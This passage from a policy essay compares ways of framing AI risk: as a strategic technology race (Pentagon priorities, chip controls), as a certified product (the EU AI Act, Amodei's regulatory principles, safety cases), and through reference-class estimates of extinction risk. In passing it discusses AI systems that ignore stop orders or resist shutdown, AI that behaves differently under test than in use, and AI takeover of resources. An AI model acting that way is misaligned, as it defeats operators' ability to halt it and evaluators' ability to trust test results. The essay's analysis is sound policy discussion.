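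In the European Commission's *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023), Vice-President Věra Jourová said that the EU wanted to be "a player, and not a playground". The EU was negotiating the AI Act in the same months, so it was treating AI both as a product that might harm its users and as an asset that rivals might take. Pandiello (2025) reported in *Six critical technologies under EU scrutiny for economic security risks* that the EU extended its risk assessments to the six remaining areas in June 2025, with investment screening and export controls among the possible remedies.

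### Why falling behind can look like the main danger

The case for this grouping begins with war, where it matters how a country's weapons compare with its enemy's. An air force may lose aircraft if its radar is a year out of date, whereas a hospital can still treat patients with last year's AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing that without a dominant technological advantage American troops "will pay the price in combat".

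The listed technologies also depend on one another. AI needs advanced chips, chips need specialised materials, and modern missiles need both. A country that controls one step in the supply chain can put pressure on everyone who needs it. The White House gives the example of rivals that control the mining and refining of critical minerals. Governments can't rely on companies to prevent this, because a company will buy from the cheapest supplier even if that supplier is in a hostile country.

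In its 2026 strategy, the White House also argues that the United States should be the first to develop technologies whose effects nobody can yet predict, so that a foreign breakthrough doesn't catch it by surprise. The strategy acknowledges that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". Officials who hold this view also see strength as the best way to keep the peace, since a rival is less likely to start a war it expects to lose.

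The argument is strongest for weapons and for supplies that a rival could cut off, and weaker for the economy as a whole. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemistry around 1900, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers partly because it trained so many ordinary engineers. If AI follows that pattern, a country with the best models could still fall behind one that has slightly worse models but uses them better in its factories and offices.

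### The Pentagon's cut from 14 areas to six

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of critical technology areas, which grew from 11 in the first Trump administration to 14 under President Joe Biden, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. In November 2025 Michael cut it to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons) and scaled hypersonics (very fast missiles). "Scaled" means moving these weapons from prototypes into mass production.

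Michael's main reason was that "fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all". In Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics*, spokesman Trevor Tiedeman said Michael had asked whether each area matched Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities, suited short projects with milestones, and needed coordination from an under secretary. Six months later, in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), Michael told Congress that the choice came from a "rigorous, data-driven and threat-informed analysis" and consultations with the armed services, intelligence agencies and industry.

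Both accounts may be true, but Tiedeman's three criteria are about management. They favour technologies that can produce something soon, and none requires an estimate of how much harm a technology could do. The short projects, called sprints, last 12 to 36 months. Michael made one senior official responsible for results in each area. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that he wanted to leave longer-term innovation to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and basic research to universities.

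The cut was also smaller than it looks from the number of areas alone. Tiedeman said that work on future wireless networks, sensing and cyber operations would continue under the quantum heading, and that all the officials in charge of the old areas would stay in the research office. In *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas*, DefenseScoop expected applied AI to include work on computing, software and human-machine interfaces.

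"Applied artificial intelligence" covers almost anything the department might do with AI, from office work to combat. Michael's statement lists faster decisions for commanders, systems that work at the front when communications fail, intelligence analysis, and predictions of what supplies troops will need. The best-documented example is GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial language models. In its first five months, 1.4 million users entered 65 million prompts. Few of them can have relied on it, since that is about nine prompts per user a month.

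Michael also described how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to write an operations order, the document that tells every unit what to do. An order of this size normally takes a team six to nine months, but nine writers took six weeks to produce one for an exercise. Michael did not tell Congress how good the order was or how many mistakes the staff had to correct.

The Pentagon had called the field "trusted AI and autonomy" on its old list. The change to "applied" fits the new emphasis on delivery, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon stopped caring about reliability. Lopez (2025) notes in the official news story *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* that, under the president's AI plan, the department must make sure its use of AI is secure and reliable.

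### What the budget shows

A place on the Pentagon's list used to have little effect on funding. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most of the people overseeing the priority areas in the first Trump administration "were in charge of roadmaps, but not money". Some of those who did control budgets refused to follow the roadmaps.

The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, requests $46 billion for government-owned AI computing in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It also requests $2.4 billion for a mostly secret programme called AI-enabled deterrence and $0.5 billion for demonstration projects. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the $46 billion as funding for a multi-year effort. The sum includes $4.2 billion for buying equipment, a budget line that received nothing in the two previous years, according to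 Defence Blog, a military news site.

But the department only requested this money, and it put all $48.9 billion in a part of the budget that depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that some members objected to using reconciliation to fund priorities, and that Congress had passed neither of the regular defence bills by 3 September 2026.

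Spending also matches the list only loosely. In the same overview, the department requests $53.6 billion for drones, more than for AI, although drones are not one of the six areas. Some of that money overlaps with the list, including $13.5 billion for contested logistics. The department also requested less for early-stage research. In the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), basic research falls by 11%, from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion, and applied research by 23%, from $7.94 billion to $6.09 billion. These cuts fit Michael's preference for quick results, but they are hard to reconcile with the plan to leave basic research to universities, which depend on such funding.

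### What happens to accidents and loss of control

An official who groups AI with these technologies will see a rival's progress as the main harm. The natural remedies are more domestic funding and restrictions on rivals. The 2026 strategy recommends tighter research security, screening of foreign investment, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and export controls. It also treats overly cautious research cultures as a problem.

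Suppose testers find that a military planning system sometimes carries on after an operator tells it to stop, and that fixing the fault would take six months. The official can easily describe the harm from the delay, which is that a rival gets half a year to make progress. The strategy gives the official no comparable way to describe the harm from using the system as it is. The armed forces have their own reasons to fix such faults, because commanders don't want software that ignores orders. But they have less reason to worry about a system that obeys them and endangers people elsewhere.

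The other technologies on the list make it easy to overlook the risk that an AI system could resist being switched off, since a hypersonic missile raises no such concern. Biotechnology is the closest parallel because a dangerous organism can escape, but when the White House explains why biotechnology could transform security, it mentions an adversary's engineered weapons and not a laboratory accident.

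The 2026 list includes some safety research. One of its 12 AI subfields is "interpretability and control", research on understanding what goes on inside AI models and keeping them under human direction. But it appears as another technology in which the United States should lead. The White House also accepts that rivals sometimes gain from restraining themselves together, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons. An official could use that reasoning to argue for limits on AI, although the White House doesn't.

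Critics of these policies often also assume that the main danger is falling behind. Defense One (2026) quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, who complained that the United States was dismantling the foundations of its scientific lead while China invested more. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that one critic called the absence of open-weight models from the 2026 list a huge oversight that would help China. Anyone, including criminals, can download and run these models, and they can't be recalled, but the complaint doesn't cover that danger.

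### Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

Two twentieth-century analogies support this way of thinking. Sputnik illustrates the shock of finding that a rival is ahead, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the model for the effort that should follow.

Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment, and Americans later applied the comparison to themselves. Schmidt's commission wrote in 2021 that AlphaGo's success had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. As Boine notes, the commission also conceded that the United States and China were not working separately, as the Americans and Soviets had in the space race. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning, and Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

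In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A year later the White House compared its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Michael told Congress that the original project had shown how fast a government could mobilise scientists and industry. Schmidt, however, came to oppose such a project for superintelligence and was one of Hendrycks's co-authors on mutual assured AI malfunction.

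People who use these analogies seldom mention that in both cases Americans overestimated their rival. Sputnik helped create the fear of a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy made an issue in the 1960 election. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States had. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the news.

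Governments have underestimated rivals too. In 1949 American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. These cases can't show whether Americans now overestimate China's progress in AI, but they give officials good reason to check how far ahead a rival is before spending money or skipping tests to catch up.

### Whether AI is an arms race

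Some scholars reject the idea of an AI arms race. Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that AI is a collection of techniques with many uses, rather than a weapon. Governments could compare their numbers of battleships or warheads, but AI has no equivalent count. AI development also has no obvious finishing line, and one country's progress can help another. If a Chinese laboratory develops a better way to detect cancer, American patients may benefit.

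Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, added in 2021 that armed forces were spending too little on AI to be in an arms race, in which rivals build up their forces unusually fast. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 weakens this point. It includes $48.9 billion for AI, or 3.4% of the $1.45 trillion total, although much of the computing would also serve ordinary office work.

Defenders of the race framing reply that the competition exists whatever people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China subsidises its own chip makers, and companies in both countries hurry to release better models. Scharre largely agrees. He worries that armed forces will cut corners on testing for fear of being second, which could happen even without an arms race in the strict sense.

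The reply shows that there is competition, but not that winning it justifies the risks of hurrying, which depends on how long a lead lasts. If AI can increasingly do AI research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close. If rivals can soon copy each advance, the same lead matters much less. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to figures from the foreign policy analyst Michael Schiffer cited by The Next Web. Chinese models are therefore spreading widely despite American restrictions, but the figure doesn't show that they match the best American ones.

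Believing in a race can also help create it. Boine argues that a leaked American plan for a 5G mobile network without China, reported in 2018, showed Beijing that it could lose access to American technology and probably made it hurry to develop its own. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from China's existing plans, since its government had already set out to reduce its dependence on foreign chips in a 2015 industrial strategy.

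### Chip controls with two justifications

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres in other countries, because the chips never entered China. To close that gap, the government can require licences for data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

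Someone who fears falling behind can support licence requirements for advanced chips, because a rival developer that loses access to those chips will probably take longer to train each new model.

Someone who fears losing control of AI can support the licences for a separate reason, whether or not they accept the first. If fewer companies can train the most capable models, governments have fewer companies to watch, and the leading developers may feel able to spend more time on testing. Licensing also gives officials practice in identifying who uses large amounts of computing power, a skill they would need for any international agreement to limit that use.

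The two officials would disagree about what to do next. If the licences gave American companies an extra six months' lead, the first would want the companies to extend it, and the second would want them to use some of it for safety work. If China offered to let inspectors into its largest data centres in return for chips, the second might accept and the first would probably refuse. The second would also want checks on the largest training runs in the United States, which export controls don't cover.

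## The case for grouping AI with aircraft, medicines and other certified products

Export controls do not protect a country from dangerous models that companies build domestically. Many people would prefer to regulate these models the way agencies regulate aircraft and medicines. Those agencies require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, collect reports of failures afterwards, and can withdraw the product from use.

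In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best analogy for AI, at least for now. Modern economies depend on all three, and all three can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Amodei wants frontier models, the most capable ones, to pass technical tests as aeroplanes do, with the government able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

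Aviation's safety record is the best evidence for this approach. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and radar explain some of the drop, but investigators also worked out why aircraft crashed, and regulators then made every airline fix the same fault. Governments did this without banning flying or agreeing on how dangerous it would eventually become. Officials can likewise require tests of AI without deciding whether it will cause human extinction.

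### What regulators ask for before approval

| Product | Evidence the maker must supply | When the regulator can first refuse | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Analysis, ground tests and test flights showing that the design meets published rules | Before the first test flight | Compulsory repairs, grounding, independent crash investigations |
| Medicines | Laboratory and animal studies, then trials on growing numbers of people | Before the first human trial | Reports of side effects, new warnings, withdrawal |
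| Nuclear power | A safety analysis that includes accidents that have never happened | Before construction | Inspectors based at the plant, incident reports, shutdown orders |

A drug company also has to show that its product works. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. AI proposals leave it out because a general-purpose model has no single benefit to test. AI proposals could hardly copy the timetable for drug approval either. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and a language model would be obsolete long before then.

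Certification is only as reliable as the people who check the evidence. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own staff did not fully understand the software. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would face the same difficulty, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

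### How the EU AI Act borrows from product law

The EU modelled the AI Act on its product safety laws, which since 1985 have typically set general safety requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The maker of a toy usually checks it against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For riskier products, such as lifts, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

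The Act applies this method to AI by sorting systems according to their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts most of its demands on systems it classes as high-risk. These are either part of products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys, or stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among these areas. The same language model could therefore be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but face few rules when it summarises a meeting.

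Under the EU AI Act, a developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. But most developers of stand-alone systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. For these systems, the Act works more like the rules for toys than those for medicines, because no official examines the evidence before they go on sale.

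Sorting AI by use failed for general-purpose models, so legislators gave them a separate chapter. Developers of the largest models, those the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, must test them, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The reports are meant to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. These models need no CE mark or approval before release, but the European Commission can test a model and order its withdrawal.

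Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment left the Act's structure and risk-based approach unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the EU wanted the technical standards to be ready before enforcement began.

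In December 2026, European employers can buy software that ranks job applicants before the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it, although data protection and discrimination law already do. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which fit product law least well, have applied since August 2025.

The delay points to a weakness in the comparison. Aviation's standards are detailed because regulators wrote many of them after crashes, whereas the standards bodies had to write Europe's AI standards largely in advance. Amodei describes a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. When the company sets requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

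### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

Laws on frontier AI have mostly adopted the paperwork requirements of product regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and foreign rules share many of the same measures, including requirements to write and publish a safety framework and to assess risks. These measures give outsiders something to check, but on their own they let the developer decide whether the model is safe enough.

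Some American proposals would require testing but not approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyses one that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. An aviation regulator with the same powers would have to let an untested airliner carry passengers if it missed its deadline for testing.

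Anthropic's framework, published with Amodei's June essay, would let the government block or delay a release. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same figure as in the EU Act, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that it can afford and a competitor can't, but these thresholds exempt small companies.

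Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outside organisations it licensed, would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
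- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A new model much more capable than earlier ones could not help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, Amodei named the FAA as the precedent for testing and blocking models. In the November essay, he invokes product liability law, which lets people sue over harm from defective goods. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants regulation "in addition to" those rules and says neither is enough alone.

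Two of the principles look more like nuclear regulation. A power company needs permission before it builds a reactor, and Amodei would let the government block a model before it is trained. The embedded evaluators resemble the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases at every American nuclear power plant.

The waiting period has no counterpart in the regulation of aircraft or medicines, because those products aren't used to design their successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and supports the rule but wants a longer wait.

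Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

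### Risk as a failure rate

Someone who thinks of AI as a certified product tends to see its danger as a failure rate, like crashes per million flights or side effects per thousand patients. That makes the danger seem manageable, since engineers can find a fault, fix it and measure the rate again. A failure rate also lets officials compare products or set a limit that all of them must meet.

Testing works well for known defects. To find out whether hiring software marks down women, a tester can submit thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the woman ranks lower. The developer can then change the software and repeat the test.

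Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Under American and European guidance, a fault that could destroy a large airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this directly would take about three billion flight hours, or more than three centuries with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

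Aircraft makers get round this by calculating how often systems will fail together. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Such rates mean little for software, so regulators instead examine how carefully the maker wrote and tested it. The calculation also works only if the systems fail independently. The 737 MAX software relied on one sensor, so it had no independent reading to protect it if that sensor failed. An AI developer who uses one copy of a model to check another can't assume independence either, because both copies may make the same mistake.

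Rare failures matter more when a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but if users gave the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure would occur about a hundred times a day.

A failure rate also applies only to what the tester knew to test. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model. Anyone who had certified it on the lower score would have badly underestimated its ability. Users can also give a model new tools or train it further, whereas an airline needs approval before it makes a major change to an aircraft.

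A regulator also cannot assume that a product behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception, but an AI system that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two without anyone intending it.

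The Institute for Law & AI points out that treating AI as a product can also miss risks that arise while a company is still developing it. A thief could steal a model before its release, or the company could use the model to build a stronger one that its developers don't understand. The product framing also deals poorly with violations of people's rights that don't resemble ordinary consumer harm.

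### Safety cases and staged approval

Regulators in other dangerous industries use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer has to write it, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain required one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

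A developer can make a safety case for AI without relying on a failure rate. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed several kinds of argument for this in 2024. The simplest is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model is too capable for that argument to hold, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well without them. Each argument is harder to support than the one before.

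Staged approval lets a regulator check a product several times, starting before anyone uses it. A drug company needs clearance before it gives a new compound to a few volunteers, and has to report what it learns before it moves on to thousands of patients. An AI developer could similarly need approval before a large training run, before its own staff used the model and before the public did. The regulator could review its approval if users discovered a new ability. Amodei's November principles would cover all these stages, so the objection that product rules come too late for AI is much weaker against them than against the rules for toys.

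But a safety case can persuade its readers and still be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who worked on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years. An AI company could make the same mistake about a new model if the previous ones had caused no disaster.

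Lifland doubts that regulators can judge AI safety cases yet. So little is known about assessing these risks that Lifland expects any decision to block a model to be a contested judgement call. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies. But to slow development, Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check without deciding whether a model is safe.

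Certification also assumes that careful engineers can make a product that passes, as they could with airliners. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can also make the risks of AI very small. If nobody can show that a superintelligent system is safe, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a ban until someone could. In the June essay, Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material that could go into a weapon more than they resemble aeroplanes, and that they might then need stricter rules than the FAA's.

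## Whether past cases can give a probability for AI catastrophe

A regulator deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, and so does a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing one. A single analogy can't supply a probability, so a few forecasters have tried to calculate one from larger sets of past cases. Others think any such number only reflects the forecaster's choice of cases.

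### Reference class tennis

In 2009 a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued that superhuman AI was very unlikely to bring a new world, because people have often predicted one and have always been wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the writer's own view belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and that these have also always been wrong. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new class that favours its own conclusion.

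Yudkowsky points out that the experiments supporting reference class forecasting involve tasks such as predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, which changes little from year to year. He accepts the method when a forecaster has a dozen cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. Someone predicting AI decades ahead may have a hundred possible classes, none with cases that similar to it. Yudkowsky objects that choosing one assumes the conclusion, and he would call the result an analogy.

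A record of failure also can't show by itself whether success is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. In 1900, attempts to build a perpetual motion machine and attempts to fly a powered aeroplane both had a success rate of zero. Physics ruled out only the perpetual motion machine, but an official who knew only the success rates could not have told which inventors to take seriously.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, once urged people to take the outside view far more often, but in 2021 he proposed dropping the term. He had noticed people using it to mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that outside views improve forecasts comes from reference classes, so people who use the term for other habits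 claim support they don't have. Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to name their method, because anyone who says "my reference class is past inventions" can be asked why they chose that class. Some readers preferred to keep the term but say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

Forecasters often choose a reference class because of what they already believe about AI. Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky might class it with the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer fits the class Manheim attributes to Hanson. Manheim advises consulting several classes, which helps, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each.

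### Whether AI can be an exception

Critics of Yudkowsky's position reply that "AI is different" can protect a belief from any evidence. A believer can dismiss earlier false alarms by saying that no earlier technology was intelligent, and practical obstacles by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round them. Nobody can observe such a system yet, so nothing that happens today counts against the claim. The critics also distrust long chains of argument about something unprecedented, because historians still disagree about the causes of events for which they have full archives.

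A claim that AI is an exception can be testable, though untestability is a good objection to people who won't say what would change their minds. Someone who thinks AI is unlike electricity because it could pursue goals of its own can predict that AI systems will sometimes resist being switched off in tests, and then run the tests. People who call AI a normal technology have to meet the same standard, and Narayanan did when he said his framework would fail if AI could carry on AI research without people.

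Some arguments for treating AI as an exception can also be tested against history. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), observes that most of these arguments concern intelligence in general. If any intelligent being tends to gather resources at the expense of others, clever animals should have done so. Humans have, but Freitas-Groff cites the researcher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

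Freitas-Groff considers reference class tennis a fair complaint, but doesn't think it rules out using reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results shows what range is reasonable. Comparing the classes also shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low probability.

### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Freitas-Groff has made the fullest attempt to estimate the danger of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) from past cases. The attempt uses six classes of cases, five of which give a probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction within fifty years.

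| Class | What Freitas-Groff used | Average chance of extinction in 50 years | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Animals that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | Hunting and disease may have no counterpart in AI |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that people could have feared would end humanity | 3.9% | Nobody has seen a human extinction, so the starting assumption matters a great deal |
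| Defective products | Recalls of cars and meat, and drugs that proved unsafe | 2.3% | A defect that kills a user is very far from extinction |
| AI systems so far | Reported accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | There have been too few fatal accidents to extrapolate from |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, engineered diseases and others | 0.0054% | An AI system could pursue a goal, but an asteroid can't |

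Freitas-Groff uses the sixth class, governments and corporations, to estimate how much of humanity's resources AGI might control, because a large organisation can do things no individual could and so is in some sense a superhuman intelligence. The classes that measure control of resources give estimates from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. On these figures, AGI is much more likely to take over a large share of the world than to kill everyone. But governments and corporations consist of people, who may hand over resources to them more willingly than to a machine.

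Each figure in the table is a weighted average of several estimates. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to estimates that nearly duplicated each other. In the overall average, newly dominant species counted most, followed by known extinction threats, and the other classes counted much less. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are chosen and combined.

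Freitas-Groff calls this "a rough, non-academic exercise" and encourages readers to change the weights and adjust the results. The estimate based on AI accidents is especially weak, because none of the statistical distributions that Freitas-Groff tried fitted the data. Freitas-Groff concludes that the classes give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation about AI, but that most of them don't support the view that doom is more likely than not.

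The type of average matters almost as much as the class. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, whereas a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small estimates pull it down much further. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's overall figure is about 4% with an arithmetic mean and 0.03% with a geometric mean. The choice also changes which class looks riskier. Newly dominant species have the higher arithmetic mean, but their geometric mean is 0.5%, compared with 2.8% for threatening inventions. An official calculating expected deaths should normally use the arithmetic mean, because a 50% chance that the true risk is 10% adds five percentage points to the expected risk, however small the other estimate is.

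### Where the 6.7% comes from

The highest figure in the table is based on what happened to other animals as people spread around the world. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. The share is 67% when counted by genus, a group of related species.

Those figures treat humans as the only relevant newcomer. If the reference class is great apes, it has eight living species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the seven besides humans, so the average share of megafauna lost per species is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. If the class is primates, there are about 450 species, and the average falls to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points and plant-eating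 mammals didn't raise it.

Freitas-Groff's 6.7% estimate combines two assumptions about how fast AGI would act. The first is that AGI would work at the pace of humans, who took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, which would put the chance of extinction within fifty years close to zero. The second is that speed depends on how much computation an intelligent being performs, in which case AGI could do in fifty years what took humans millennia.

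Nearly all the large numbers in this class therefore come from one species, humans. Dividing the effects of humans by eight or by 450 changes the answer but doesn't add another case in which a more intelligent newcomer caused mass extinction. Freitas-Groff also treats the share of species that died out as the chance that humans will, although humans, unlike mammoths, can plan a defence and design the newcomer. The calculation is careful, but it puts a number on an analogy and is much weaker evidence than Flyvbjerg's 46 railways that went over budget.

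### What the class does to a cost-benefit case

Consider a country of 69 million people, roughly the population of the UK. Multiplying its population by the chance of extinction gives the expected number of deaths over fifty years:

| Class | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 69 million × 0.00539% | about 3,700 |
| Threatening inventions | 69 million × 3.94% | about 2.7 million |
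| Newly dominant species | 69 million × 6.69% | about 4.6 million |

An expected toll of 3,700 doesn't mean that 3,700 people will die. It represents a very small chance that everyone will.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the government could spend £1 billion on safety measures that would remove one-hundredth of the risk, and that it values each death prevented at £2 million. If the probability of extinction is based on known extinction threats, the measures would prevent 37 expected deaths, worth £74 million, and the finance ministry should refuse the money. If it is based on threatening inventions, the benefit would be about £54 billion, and if on newly dominant species, about £92 billion. The ministry would approve the spending on either of the last two estimates, so it doesn't need to choose between them. It only needs to know whether the chance of extinction is above about 0.07%,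 or 1 in 1,400, the point at which the measures' benefit equals their cost.

Even the lowest class can pass that test if the official uses a different probability from it. The 0.0054% figure allows for the chance that a large asteroid strike or a biological attack won't happen in the next fifty years. Freitas-Groff also estimates the chance of extinction if such an event does happen, which averages 0.12%. Someone who expects AGI to arrive soon, and to be most dangerous when it does, has reason to use that figure. With it, the benefit rises to about £1.7 billion, and the ministry should approve the measures.

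The least certain number may be the one-hundredth, the assumed effect of the safety measures on the chance of extinction. The government would have no record of how far any safety measure reduces that chance. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the measures would fail on every estimate here.

An official can also start from the probability a class gives and adjust it as evidence comes in. But to move from 0.0054% to 6.7%, the official would need evidence about 1,300 times as likely if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. Few observations are that decisive, so two officials who start from different classes could see the same test results and still reach very different probabilities.

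### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

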